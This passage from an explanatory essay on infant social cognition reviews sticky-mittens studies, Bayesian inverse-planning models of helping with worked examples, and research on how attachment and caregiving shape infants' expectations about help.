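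Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed 17 mittens studies and judged that the training consistently affects how infants see other people's actions. They count six independent samples that show this effect, but one is from Liu and colleagues' 2019 study, which didn't train any infants, so five is a fairer count. Woodward or Sommerville took part in four of those five, and the fifth is from Skerry and colleagues. A large replication by a team with no stake in the result would be more convincing than another small one.

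The mittens may not make infants better at reaching. In *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to two weeks of daily practice with the mittens, two weeks of watching a parent move the toys, or no training. The mittens did not improve reaching. The project was also meant to cover how infants see other people's actions, but the paper reports only reaching and grasping. In a smaller study, *Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens*, only infants with *non-sticky* mittens ended up touching toys while looking at them more often than untrained infants did.

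Those programmes lasted about two weeks and Sommerville's lasted minutes, so they do not test quite the same thing. Still, if the mittens change how infants see a reach without improving the infants' own reaching, a new motor skill is unlikely to explain the change.

*Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2023) pooled data from 650 infants aged two to four months to compare possible reasons for their success. In one analysis of tasks like Woodward's, unambiguous evidence about the goal increased infants' looking at the unexpected event, relative to the expected one, by about 3.4 seconds. Training increased it by about one second, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. In a more complex model, the evidence for both effects was weaker.

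This comparison puts mittens training at a disadvantage. The trained infants included 30 whom Gerson and Woodward had deliberately tested with unfamiliar toys, and the data did not include Sommerville's original study. The estimate for unambiguous goals adds little independent support to Woo and colleagues' experiments, because 48 of its 60 infants came from them.

Even researchers who emphasise infants' own experience have become cautious about the mechanism. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2025), in *Advances in understanding the perception-production link*, conclude that acting influences how infants see others' actions, but not necessarily because infants reactivate a motor plan. Practice also gives infants information about cause and effect, and more chances to watch hands in action.

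### Principle or facts?

These experiments suggest that infants learn facts from using the mittens and apply to them an expectation they already have. Three-month-olds who had never reached around a barrier expected other people to stop doing so once the barrier was gone, and some had this expectation without any training. It is also hard to see how acting could teach an infant what a goal is. Woo and colleagues point out that this idea assumes infants understand their *own* goals. If an infant starts with only sensations of light, sound and movement, it would have as much trouble seeing a goal in its own arm movements as in anyone else's.

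But infants could still learn this expectation before they can reach, by watching people for three months, as Liu and colleagues and Skerry and colleagues accept. Three-month-olds also have some experience of aiming their hands. Van den Berg and Gredebäck cite evidence that even fetuses at 22 weeks move their hands differently depending on where the movement will end. The experiments therefore count against the idea that infants learn about goals from grasping objects, but not against every kind of learning.

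The infants may also have responded without understanding efficiency. Liu and colleagues note that no one has shown that three-month-olds compare how much effort different paths take. Once the barrier is gone, the arched reach is a familiar event with something missing, while the direct reach is a new event, so infants may notice the missing barrier only when they see the arched reach. They would still have to pay special attention to objects that stand in someone's way, since a barrier elsewhere did not have the same effect. Noticing that such an object is missing takes less understanding than expecting people to act efficiently, and may be easier to learn.

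### From reading goals to liking helpers

Goal reading could be innate even if the liking for helpers is learned, as Spelke's position allows. Learning accounts would then have to explain only how infants learn whom to like, and not also how they learn what a goal is.

Conversely, infants might have an innate liking for those who further others' goals that has no effect until experience teaches them to recognise those goals. Similarly, people have to learn to read before a letter can make them sad, but it does not follow that they learned to be sad. This complicates the tests based on age and experience, because finding that a preference for helpers appears only after the right experience would not show whether infants had learned to like helpers or only to recognise goals.

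Recognising help also takes more than reading one goal. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* found that infants recognised what the character in need of help was trying to do, but did not distinguish a helper that made this easier from one that made a similar movement with little or no benefit. The researchers tentatively conclude that infants struggle to see helping as an action whose goal is to further someone else's goal. If so, an infant could understand what the climber is trying to do without recognising that the helper is helping.

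The hill scene is probably harder to understand than the scenes in these experiments. The circle that jumped the block reached the other circle every time, and Woodward's actor always got her toy. The climber never reaches the top unaided, so the infant has to infer its goal from failed attempts. Six-month-olds who pass Woodward's test may therefore still not understand what the climber is doing, which is one possible reason for the null result in 37 laboratories. It is even less certain that five-day-olds understand it, since according to Liu and colleagues, no one had shown as of 2019 that newborns see agents as causing things to happen.

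The narrowness of the mittens effect is also a problem for the idea that infants generalise from their own frustrations. Infants who had learned from handling one bear and ball did not apply the lesson to other toys. For their own frustrations to explain why they like the helper on the hill, infants would have to extend what they learned from being handed a toy to a wooden circle on a slope. Months of varied experience may well teach more general lessons than three minutes with the mittens, but supporters of this account need to show that it does.

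Researchers could use the mittens to separate understanding a goal from liking those who help achieve it. They could give three-month-olds the usual training, then show them someone failing to reach one of the toys the infants had handled, with one character moving it closer and another moving it away. If infants innately like helpers and lack only an understanding of reaching, trained infants should prefer the helper almost at once, while untrained infants should show a weaker preference or none. If infants must first learn from experience to like helpers, a few minutes with the mittens should let them understand the reach without making them favour either character. The study would need a separate check that the trained infants had understood the reach, and far more than 15 infants in each group.

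## A Bayesian model of how an observer identifies a helper

To see a push as help, an observer has to work out what the climber wants and whether the pusher is trying to bring it about. Inverse planning is a mathematical account of how an observer could do both. The observer considers which goals would make each agent's actions sensible and uses probability to compare them. The account specifies what infants would have to know or assume to recognise help, which makes it easier to ask which parts they could have learned.

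### Working backwards from effort

Inverse planning often starts from the *naive utility calculus*, a set of assumptions that people seem to make about one another without noticing. Reaching a goal brings an agent some reward, and acting costs it some effort. The agent tends to choose the action with the highest utility, where

utility = reward − cost.

An observer who knows the rewards and costs can predict what the agent will do. Usually, though, the observer sees only the action and has to work backwards with Bayes' rule:

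P(rewards and costs | action) ∝ P(action | rewards and costs) × P(rewards and costs).

The left side is the probability of a set of rewards and costs after the observer has seen the action. It is proportional to the probability that an agent with those rewards and costs would act that way, multiplied by the prior, their probability before the observer saw the action. If a girl wades through mud to reach one swing but won't step over a puddle to reach another, an observer will conclude that she prefers the first.

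The barrier experiment suggested that infants expect agents to take the shortest available path. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) asked in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* whether infants also treat effort as a sign of how much an agent wants something. In their first animation, a circle jumped a low barrier to reach a square but refused a medium one. To reach a triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a tall one. It therefore reached each shape equally often. The researchers then removed the barriers, put the circle midway between the two shapes and had it approach one of them. In two further experiments, they replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different width.

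| Obstacle | Infants | Looking when the circle chose the shape it had worked less for | Looking when it chose the shape it had worked harder for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

Each difference is modest, but all three are in the same direction, and chance alone would produce a pooled difference this large in fewer than one in 1,000 experiments. No single visible feature, such as path height or length, distinguished the harder action in all three versions. Liu and colleagues also compared several computational models and found that only a model with general variables for both cost and reward accounted for these and earlier results.

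The design allows a simpler explanation. The circle went to the triangle but not to the square when it faced the medium obstacle. An infant who remembered only this might expect the circle to choose the triangle again, without weighing effort against reward.

### Putting one agent's reward inside another's

A girl who wants a swing is rewarded by the swing, but a helper's reward comes from someone else's success. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, express this by making one agent's utility depend on another's reward. For the hill task, their formula becomes

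helper's utility = ρ × climber's reward − cost of acting.

The number ρ represents how much the agent cares about the climber's outcome compared with its own effort. It is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which restates the model, also gives a neutral agent a ρ of zero.

This definition isn't tied to any particular movement, so giving a push, clearing away a boulder and stepping aside can all count as helping if they are sensible choices for someone who wants the other agent to succeed. The helper also has to estimate the climber's reward, so what an observer can infer from the helper's actions depends on what the helper knows.

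Real agents do not always choose the best action, so the model uses a softmax rule, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × the action's utility). The larger β is, the more reliably the agent chooses the best action.

### One push, then another

Suppose the climber's payoff is 2 if it reaches the top, 0 if nobody intervenes and −2 if it ends up at the bottom. Pushing in either direction lowers the pusher's own payoff by 0.5, and β is 1. The observer initially thinks the other character is equally likely to be a helper (ρ = 1), neutral (ρ = 0) or a hinderer (ρ = −1).

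A helper that pushes the climber up gets a utility of 1 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while a hinderer that does the same gets −1 × 2 − 0.5 = −2.5. The same calculation gives the remaining utilities, and the softmax rule turns them all into probabilities.

| Character | Utility of pushing up | Utility of doing nothing | Utility of pushing down | Probability of pushing up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 1.5 | 0 | −2.5 | 0.81 |
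| Neutral | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| Hinderer | −2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.01 |

Now the character pushes the climber up. Because the three priors are equal, they cancel, and the probability that the character is a helper is 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.27 + 0.01), or about 0.74. The push has almost ruled out a hinderer, but a neutral character might still have pushed the climber for no particular reason. After a second upward push, the observer squares each of the three probabilities of pushing up, and the probability of a helper rises to about 0.90.

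If pushing takes 1.5 units of effort instead of 0.5, a single push raises the probability that the character is a helper to 0.79, because a neutral character would be less likely to make that effort. If the character does nothing, "neutral" becomes the most probable description, at 0.56.

Suppose instead that the observer has no idea whether the climber wants to be at the top or the bottom, but the pusher does know. After an upward push, the pusher is equally likely to be a helper or a hinderer, with a probability of 0.37 each. This would explain why infants in Hamlin's laboratory had no reliable preference when the climber's eyes were loose and didn't show where it was trying to go.

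If the pusher has no idea what the climber wants, a push in either direction is as likely to harm the climber as to benefit it. A well-meaning pusher then has no more reason to push up than a malicious one, so the observer's probabilities stay at one in three.

### Adults watching a maze

Ullman and colleagues tested their model on 20 adults, who watched a large agent and a small one move around a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of these but often failed to move where it tried to go. The large agent's goal was to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it. It could push the small agent around, and in half of the 24 scenarios it could also move a boulder. The researchers stopped each scenario at four points and asked participants which of the four goals the large agent had.

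The rival model used ten visual cues, such as how far the large agent had just moved and how close it was to the small one. Ullman and colleagues set the weight of each cue by fitting the model to the participants' answers. They then correlated each model's probabilities with people's judgments, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Large agent's goal | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
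|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All four | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The cue model did slightly better for the flower and the tree, but it gave helping and hindering about equal probability in many clips where people were confident that the large agent was doing one or the other. By the end of the full videos, the goal people judged most likely was also the most probable under the inverse-planning model in 23 of the 24 scenarios.

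However, the maze experiment is evidence against the rival model's ten cues more than against cues in general. Those cues included the small agent's distance from each object but not whether that distance was growing or shrinking, which is probably the most obvious visual sign of whether someone is being helped. SocialGNN, the network that received information about contact and movement, later did better than a goal-inference model on familiar kinds of animation.

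The better evidence for inverse planning is that the cue model transferred poorly to new situations. When Ullman and colleagues trained the cue model on scenarios without a moving boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, its correlation with people's judgments was only 0.42. When they swapped the training and test scenarios, the correlation was 0.36. Inverse planning handles boulders more easily because clearing a path and giving a push can both increase the small agent's expected reward.

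A network also has to learn each new kind of judgment from examples, whereas an inverse planner infers agents' goals and relations together. The original SocialGNN recognised only relations between agents. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) describes training it on 500 videos to identify goals as well.

People's judgments did not always match the model's predictions. In one scenario, the small agent was already close to the flower when the large agent pushed it one step nearer and then left for the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it was not strong evidence, because the small agent would soon have reached the flower anyway and a rational helper would have saved its energy. People may have been using a simpler rule, such as that pushing someone the way they are going is helpful. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often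 help others towards goals they will probably never reach, which the model doesn't allow for.

Participants may also have thought of helping only because it was one of the four answers. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023) point out this limitation in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, but they still regard a utility-based concept as the best description of how adults understand help.

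A single number for how much one agent cares about another may not be enough to describe more complicated interactions. *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2021) compared three models on five kinds of social interaction. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are a standard mathematical description of step-by-step planning.) An inverse-planning model identified two of the kinds correctly more than three-quarters of the time, but the other three only 20 to 28 percent of the time. It averaged 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for a cue-based model and 73 percent for the paper's new model.

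### Do ten-month-olds consider what a helper knows?

Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, applied inverse planning to infants. Ninety ten-month-olds watched a lion puppet behind a wall with two openings, with a toy duck in front of one and a toy flower in front of the other. Four times, the lion looked through both openings and took the same toy, even though the toys swapped places between turns. Doors then blocked the openings, and the lion jumped up and down behind the wall but couldn't get over it.

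Two elephants took turns lifting a door. One always let the lion reach the toy it had taken before, and the second always let it reach the other toy. The elephants made the same movement, and the lion got a toy every time. Which elephant was more helpful therefore depended on what the lion wanted, and whether either elephant *meant* to help depended on what that elephant knew. The researchers varied both the lion's preference and the elephants' knowledge.

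| What the lion could choose from at first | Were the elephants watching? | Infants who chose the elephant that gave access to the earlier toy |
|---|---|---|
| Two toys | Yes | 24 of 30 |
| Two toys | No | 14 of 30 |
| One toy | Yes | 14 of 30 |

In the third condition, the lion took the only toy available, so it showed no preference. Infants favoured one elephant only when the lion had shown a preference and both elephants had been there to see it. If infants chose between the elephants at random, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur in about one in 700 experiments.

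The study's computational model leaves out costs. It assumes that each elephant has some unknown tendency to adopt the lion's goal, oppose it or do something unrelated, and that the lion strongly prefers one toy, without specifying which. Given these priors, one reach for the duck when the flower is also present raises the lion's estimated preference for the duck from 0.5 to 0.75, and four reaches raise it to about 0.86. An elephant that watched can make the same inference, while the estimate of one that was away stays at 0.5.

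Hamlin and colleagues compared this full model with three kinds of rival using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the infants' choices are under one model than under another. In the strict comparison, each model predicted a particular percentage of infants making a given choice. In the lenient one, it predicted only whether that percentage would be above 50 or equal to 50.

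| Model | Predicted choice of the first elephant, by condition | Full model favoured, strict | Full model favoured, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 75%, 50%, 50% | – | – |
| Ignores what the elephants know | 75%, 75%, 50% | 187 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |
| Treats any toy the lion took as its goal | 80%, 80%, 80% | 247,000 to 1 | 34 to 1 |
| Infants choose at random | 50%, 50%, 50% | 254 to 1 | 117 to 1 |

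The lenient figures are fairer, because a rival model shouldn't be penalized merely for predicting the wrong size of effect. They are good evidence that infants cared whether the lion had shown a preference. The evidence that infants considered what the elephants *knew* is weaker, at 5.8 to 1. It rests entirely on the second condition, where 14 of 30 infants, rather than a clear majority, chose the first elephant.

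We would also expect an even split from infants who had lost track of the story. In the second condition, the elephants were absent from the opening scenes, so they were less familiar to the infants and less connected with the lion's choices. A better control would have kept them on stage, facing away. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues suggest that infants may instead have recognised the ignorant elephant's action as helpful but not wanted to associate with an elephant that had helped by accident.

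Predicting a reversed preference would be a harder test of the full model. Suppose that the toys change places while the elephants are away, and each elephant then lifts a door, mistakenly believing that the toys are where they were before. The elephant that reveals the wrong toy was trying to give the lion the right one. If the full model describes how infants reason, they should prefer that elephant, a result that confusion could hardly produce. Hamlin and colleagues left false beliefs of this kind to later research.

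Parents closed their eyes while their infants chose, so they were less likely to influence the choice. But the groups were small, and other researchers have had trouble replicating simpler findings from the same laboratory. The study is a good example of how to test competing explanations, and it provides moderate evidence for this one.

### Caring about someone in particular

In the worked example, ρ describes the pusher's disposition, but it could instead describe the pusher's relationship with this one climber. The two readings give the same numbers in a scene with only one climber, but differ when a new climber appears. After two upward pushes, an observer who has inferred a disposition should expect the pusher to push the newcomer up with a probability of about 0.75. An observer who has inferred a relationship has learned nothing about how the pusher feels about the newcomer, and should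 still put the probability at 0.36.

In *Adopted Utility Calculus* (2022), the developmental psychologist Lindsey Powell builds an account of relationships on this idea. Powell proposes that infants understand affiliation as the extent to which one individual consistently takes on another's goals and needs. In the model's terms, ρ for that person stays positive across situations. Powell argues that this concept can explain how infants respond to imitation, similarity, fairness and social groups as well as to help. The proposal's breadth is attractive, but it also means that no single finding about helping is enough to test it. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026), Powell and colleagues studied 14- and 15-month-olds and concluded that infants do draw inferences about relationships from help.

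Caring about someone's welfare is only one part of a relationship. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, point out that co-workers may badly want one another to succeed without being close enough to eat from the same fork. They therefore leave ρ out and add a different term to the model, the discomfort of making oneself vulnerable:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ.

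Risk and intimacy both run from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. If γ is 1 and biting into someone else's burrito has a risk of 0.8, discomfort is 0.72 for near-strangers with an intimacy of 0.1, but only 0.08 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9.

Chen and colleagues tested the model in six experiments with 1,554 American adults, who read short stories and judged what the characters wanted, how they were related or what obstacles they faced. When two characters shared a burrito bite by bite, participants thought they were close. This inference was weaker if the characters were very hungry or had no knife within easy reach, because hunger or inconvenience could then explain the sharing. If the characters were only acquaintances, participants took the sharing as a sign that the two really wanted the burrito.

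The model's predictions correlated with people's average judgments at about 0.99. It did better than two simpler versions, one without discomfort and one without reward or effort, but this is less impressive than it sounds because each simpler version lacked something it needed for part of the task. A language model supplied the alternative actions and rated their risk and effort, and the researchers adjusted how the Bayesian model weighs those alternatives after looking at its errors.

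These experiments concern what pairs of adults do together, and the participants had decades of experience with shared food and social awkwardness. The experiments show that inverse planning can include relationships, but they provide no evidence that infants reason this way.

### Where the assumptions come from

Before the observer in such a model can draw any conclusion, it must assume that agents have goals, that they avoid unnecessary effort, and that one agent may care about another's success. Researchers build these assumptions into the model, along with the observer's priors. A good fit to infants' choices therefore cannot show whether infants' own assumptions and priors come from evolution or experience.

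In Bayes' rule, the "prior" is what the observer believed before this particular scene. It need not be present from birth, and may come from everything the observer has seen so far. Suppose an observer has learned that most individuals are indifferent to one another, and so starts with a probability of 0.8 for "neutral" and 0.1 each for "helper" and "hinderer". One upward push then raises the probability of a helper only to 0.27, and a second raises it to 0.52. An infant from an unusually helpful household could start out expecting most individuals to help, and be convinced by a single push.

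Liu and colleagues state that their experiments do not address the origins of this ability. Ten-month-olds cannot leap over barriers, but they have lifted their arms against gravity and watched other people exert themselves, and they might have learned about effort from these experiences. Tomer Ullman, who worked on both the maze and the elephant studies, described the alternatives in Medical Xpress' *Ten-month-old infants determine the value of a goal from how hard someone works to achieve it* (2017). Infants might start with a blank slate, with a rudimentary understanding of goals and beliefs that they build on, or with a full understanding already in place.

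Max Kleiman-Weiner, in *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, argues that experience alone can't explain how children learn morality. Nothing a child sees or hears is labelled as virtuous, and no two social situations are quite the same, yet children acquire moral concepts that extend to people they have never met. Kleiman-Weiner explains this by proposing that people represent others as having minds and motives. If this is right, children need rich assumptions about agents by the time they start learning morality. But they might have acquired those assumptions earlier, and the assumptions need not include any moral principle. The argument therefore fits more easily with Spelke's position than with an innate moral core.

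Infants may also reach the same conclusions as the model without calculating utilities, just as a connectionist network can sometimes match people's judgments without representing goals. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues point out that a full utility calculation requires comparing how much effort the climber spends after getting help and how much it would otherwise have needed. They suggest that infants may instead think of helping as *enabling*, or making possible something that was impossible before. An infant with this concept would need to distinguish success from failure but not to measure degrees of effort.

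Most experiments with infants can't separate these two concepts, because the protagonist nearly always fails until the helper arrives. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* is an exception. In it, infants did not distinguish a helper that made a task easier from one whose action had little or no benefit, which is more consistent with a concept of helping as enabling than with a full utility calculation.

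### From identifying a helper to liking one

Even if infants calculate exactly as the model does, they get only a probability that a character is a helper, and that probability does not by itself make them want to reach for the character.

To compare their model with infants' choices, Hamlin and colleagues had to add the assumption that infants would choose each elephant in proportion to how helpful it seemed. This gave them the figure of 75 percent in the first condition. If they had assumed that infants preferred hinderers, the same inference would have led to 25 percent. The model doesn't explain why infants would prefer helpers.

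With the numbers from the worked example, the character that pushes up once in the hill task has a 0.74 probability of being a helper, and the one that pushes down once has a 0.01 probability. Under Hamlin and colleagues' rule for turning these probabilities into choices, about 98 percent of infants should choose the helper, but 49 percent did in the 37-laboratory replication. The shortfall could come from the inference or from the added rule.

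Kleiman-Weiner's theory of moral learning separates the two steps and suggests how the second might be learned. In this theory, the learner represents how people trade off one person's welfare against another's, and infers those trade-offs from what people do and say. The learner also adjusts its own values to fit those of other people and its own attachments and feelings. On a theory like this, an infant could acquire its liking for helpers from the people it is attached to.

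## What infants learn from how they are cared for

If infants learn from their caregivers to like helpers, infants who receive different care should differ in how much they like helpers. But care could affect social evaluation in three ways, and nativists can accept two of them.

Care might create infants' liking for helpers, so that an infant whom nobody ever helped would never come to like them. It might change a liking that all infants start with, making it stronger, weaker or more selective. Or it might give infants facts about particular people, such as that Grandma comes when they cry and the man next door doesn't. Nativists already expect an innate capacity to combine with experience, so evidence for the second or third possibility wouldn't threaten their view, but evidence that care creates the liking would.

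### How researchers measure attachment

Most research on this question starts from attachment, the bond between an infant and a caregiver. The psychiatrist John Bowlby proposed that infants build "internal working models" from the way their caregivers treat them. These are general expectations about how people respond to someone in need, which he thought infants apply to other relationships. Tasimi's account, in which warm care comes to seem normal, is similar.

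The standard test for one-year-olds is the Strange Situation, which the psychologist Mary Ainsworth devised. A mother and her infant enter an unfamiliar room and meet a stranger. The mother leaves and returns twice, and while she is away the infant is with the stranger or briefly alone. Trained coders judge how the infant behaves when she returns. A secure infant goes to her for comfort and soon settles. An avoidant infant ignores her or turns away, while a resistant infant wants to be held but stays upset or angry. Psychologists call the avoidant and resistant patterns insecure.

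The test measures the infant's behaviour, which is only loosely related to the care it has received. *Attachment and maternal sensitivity are related to infants' monitoring of animated social interactions* (Biro, Alink and colleagues, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of 30 samples that found a correlation of 0.22 between infants' security and their mothers' sensitivity, meaning how promptly and appropriately the mothers responded to them. Differences in measured sensitivity therefore account for only about 5 percent of the differences in security. The true link may be stronger, because both measures are noisy. When two of Biro and colleagues' coders judged the same 20 infants, they disagreed in five cases about whether the infant was secure.

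Security may also reflect more than an infant's expectations of other people. *The predictive validity of the strange situation procedure* (2025) reports that security was associated with later academic skills at least as strongly as with social and emotional outcomes.

### The crying oval

In 2007 the psychologists Susan Johnson, Carol Dweck and Frances Chen tested whether infants apply their working models to strangers. They showed 21 infants aged 12 to 16 months an animation of a large oval and a small one at the foot of a steep slope. The large oval climbed to a ledge halfway up, and the small one stayed behind, pulsing and bouncing to the sound of a baby's cry. Once the infants had lost interest, they saw two endings, one in which the large oval came back and one in which it carried on up the slope.

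| Attachment | Infants | Looking when the large oval left | Looking when it returned | Infants who looked longer when it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 10 | 10.2 s | 7.3 s | 7 of 10 |
| Insecure | 11 | 6.6 s | 8.0 s | 4 of 11 |

Johnson and her colleagues concluded that secure infants were surprised to see a parent ignore a crying child and insecure infants were not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Infants Able to Distinguish Positive/Negative Parenting, Study Shows* quotes them as calling this "clear evidence" that infants' histories with their caregivers influence how they interpret the social world. That claim is too strong for evidence from 21 infants. A difference this large between the groups' looking times would arise by chance in about one in 24 experiments. For the numbers in the last column, the figure is about one in five.

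*At the intersection of social and cognitive development* (2010), by the same team and three others, followed this up and found that infants' expectations differed with their kind of attachment. Secure infants expected babies to seek comfort and caregivers to give it. Resistant infants expected babies to seek comfort but caregivers to withhold it. Avoidant infants expected babies not to seek comfort and caregivers not to offer it. These expectations match how each kind of infant behaves with its own mother, as Bowlby's theory predicts. But the groups were again small. One of the three experiments had 30 infants, and the 16 insecure ones were divided into avoidant and resistant.

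If these results hold up, infants learn more from their care than facts about particular people, because they had expectations about ovals they had never seen before. The results don't show whether care created those expectations or only adjusted them. They also don't show whom infants like, since an infant who expects mothers to walk away may still like the ones who come back.

Later studies have given the 2007 finding only partial support. Biro and colleagues showed similar animations to 60 Dutch one-year-olds and tracked their eye movements. While the two ovals were apart and still, secure infants looked more at the "parent" relative to the "baby" than insecure infants did. But security made no reliable difference while the parent was leaving or returning. Biro and colleagues point out that the infants saw both endings repeatedly, so this was not a direct test of surprise. They had also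 said beforehand that secure infants might look at the parent more, because caregivers mattered more to them, or less, because they were confident of its return, so either result would give their account little support.

In *The longitudinal predictive significance of maternal sensitivity for infant attachment cognitions*, Putrich, Patrick and colleagues at the University of Missouri are rating how sensitive mothers are when their infants are four months old, then testing the infants' expectations at about 14 months. In interim results from 38 infants who saw a puppet leave a crying baby, the infants looked about equally long whether the puppet came back or kept going. In a second scene, a woman folding laundry hears a baby cry in a stroller. Twenty infants looked for 40.6 seconds when she ignored the baby and 29.6 seconds when she comforted it, so as a group they seem to have expected her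 to comfort it.

Infants with more sensitive mothers looked relatively longer at the woman who ignored the baby (a correlation of 0.17), as Bowlby's theory predicts. But they looked relatively less at the puppet that kept going (−0.25). With 17 and 35 infants, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, so care may have had no effect on either expectation.

Putrich and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which infants of 4, 8 and 12 months expected an adult to comfort a crying baby. Most infants have this expectation at four months despite differences in their care, which suggests that care adjusts it rather than creates it. Still, almost every four-month-old has been picked up and soothed hundreds of times, even those whose parents are slower to respond than most, so infants could have learned it. Luo, vanMarle and Groh (2024) write in *The Cognitive Architecture of Infant Attachment*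 that researchers know little about how infants' working models are organised.

### Why the hill might be different

The crying-oval animation resembles the hill task: one shape is stuck at the bottom of a slope and another could help. Dunfield and Johnson (2015), in *Variability in social reasoning*, ask why infants' attachment seems to matter in the animation but not in the hill task. Only about half the infants in the attachment studies were secure, yet 26 of 28 infants chose the helper in the original hill experiment. If only secure infants liked helpers and the rest chose at random, about 75 percent would choose the helper, and at least 26 of 28 would do so in only about one in 60 experiments.

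This was a good argument in 2015, but it depends on a result that 37 laboratories later failed to reproduce. The overall rate of 49 percent could still arise if secure infants tended to prefer the helper and insecure ones the hinderer. This is unlikely, because it is hard to see why an insecure infant would be drawn to a hinderer. But something similar happened with the ovals, where the results for all infants together did not differ from chance. A replication that also measured attachment could test this.

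Dunfield and Johnson suggest that the two scenes show different kinds of need. The climber has a practical problem, while the small oval is in distress and wants its mother. They predicted that attachment would affect how people see distress but not how they see practical problems. Infants can't describe what they see, so Dunfield and Johnson tested undergraduates, who also filled in a questionnaire about their close relationships. They classified students as secure if the students reported little anxiety about being abandoned and little wish to keep others at a distance.

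One group of 91 students watched a small ball fail to climb a hill while a larger ball looked on. Another 90 saw the small ball become distressed and fail to get the larger one's attention. In both groups, secure and insecure students described the small ball's goal in much the same way, although Dunfield and Johnson had expected a difference for the distress scene. A difference appeared only among 93 students who saw both problems at once, with the larger ball at the top of the hill the small one could not climb. Secure and insecure students were about equally likely to mention the hill, but insecure students were less likely to say that the small ball wanted to reach the larger one. A difference that large would occur by chance in about one in 1,000 experiments.

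Another 192 students watched the combined scene and then saw two pictures side by side. One showed the small ball at the top and the larger ball now at the bottom, and the other showed both balls together at the bottom. Secure students looked at the first picture for 1.89 seconds and the second for 1.42, while insecure students looked about equally at both. Dunfield and Johnson infer that secure students had taken reunion to be the goal and were surprised when it didn't happen. That may be so, but adults look longer at pictures for many reasons.

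These experiments suggest that attachment influences which goal people notice in an ambiguous scene. That would be an effect on detecting help rather than on liking helpers. It looks like tuning, since insecure students saw the social goal when it was the only one present. The questionnaire covered the students' current relationships, so the results can't show whether the care they received as infants affected what they noticed.

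### Could genes explain the link with care?

Attachment studies compare infants who already differ, and those differences may come from their parents' genes as well as their parents' care. Dunfield and Johnson mention evidence that variants of a gene for the oxytocin receptor, which responds to a hormone involved in social bonding, affect both infants' attachment and their attention to emotional events. If so, the same care could affect two infants differently. However, links between single genes and behaviour have often failed to replicate, and this one may too.

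In a 2003 twin study, Caroline Bokhorst and colleagues attributed about half the variation in infants' attachment security to the environment that twins share, and almost none to genes. If that is right, genes can't explain much of the difference between secure and insecure infants' expectations.

The genetic explanation remains more plausible when researchers relate infants' responses directly to their parents' characteristics, such as a mother's sensitivity or the parental values that some studies have linked to infants' brain responses to helping. Biro and colleagues tried to rule out one inherited difference, fearfulness, by sending a fur-covered remote-controlled car towards each infant and rating the infant's fear. Controlling for fearfulness did not change their results, but fearfulness is only one part of temperament. Adoptive families would provide a better test, because if care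 itself matters, adopted infants' expectations should be related to their adoptive parents' sensitivity.

Hamlin and Tan (2020), in *The Emergence of Moral Responses and Sensitivity*, report that infants who more strongly preferred helpful characters at about 12 months had fewer callous and unemotional traits at age four, as rated by their parents. The differences in infants' preferences may therefore be more than noise, but they could come from genes, care or both.

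### Rolling a ball back and forth

Experiments avoid the genetic problem, because researchers decide which children get which experience. Cortes Barragan and Dweck (2014), in *Rethinking natural altruism*, had an adult play with one- and two-year-olds in one of two ways. In reciprocal play, the adult and child took turns, for instance rolling a ball back and forth. In parallel play, the adult was just as friendly, but each played with their own toys. Afterwards the adult needed help picking some things up.

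Children who had taken turns were three times as likely to help as children who had not, according to UCLA's *Stanford psychologists show that altruism is not simply innate* (2014). In a similar experiment, older children who had taken turns were twice as likely to help. In another experiment, playing reciprocally with one adult also made young children help a different adult, so they had learned more than that the first adult was a good playmate.

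Cortes Barragan and Dweck argue that their results cast doubt on the idea that young children are naturally altruistic. The results do show that early helping depends on the situation more than that idea suggests. But a few minutes of playing with a ball can't have taught a toddler what it means to need help or why anyone would give it. The children could already help and were somewhat willing to, and the game made them more willing. Cortes Barragan similarly described play as a cue children use to judge whether someone will care for them. An innate tendency to help people who seem likely to help back would produce the same result.

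Months of such play at home might have a larger effect. *Reciprocal play fuels the social construction of early altruism*, a doctoral thesis (Cortes Barragan, 2016), reports four studies of parents, which suggest that children are more altruistic when their parents practise reciprocal play. Where parents chose for themselves how to play, however, the genetic explanation could again account for the link.

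Infants sometimes give food away without getting anything in return. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, an adult begged for pieces of fruit and kept whatever the infants handed over. Ten of the 23 infants who gave him any fruit did so every time. They may still have learned to give at home, where someone had usually given something back.

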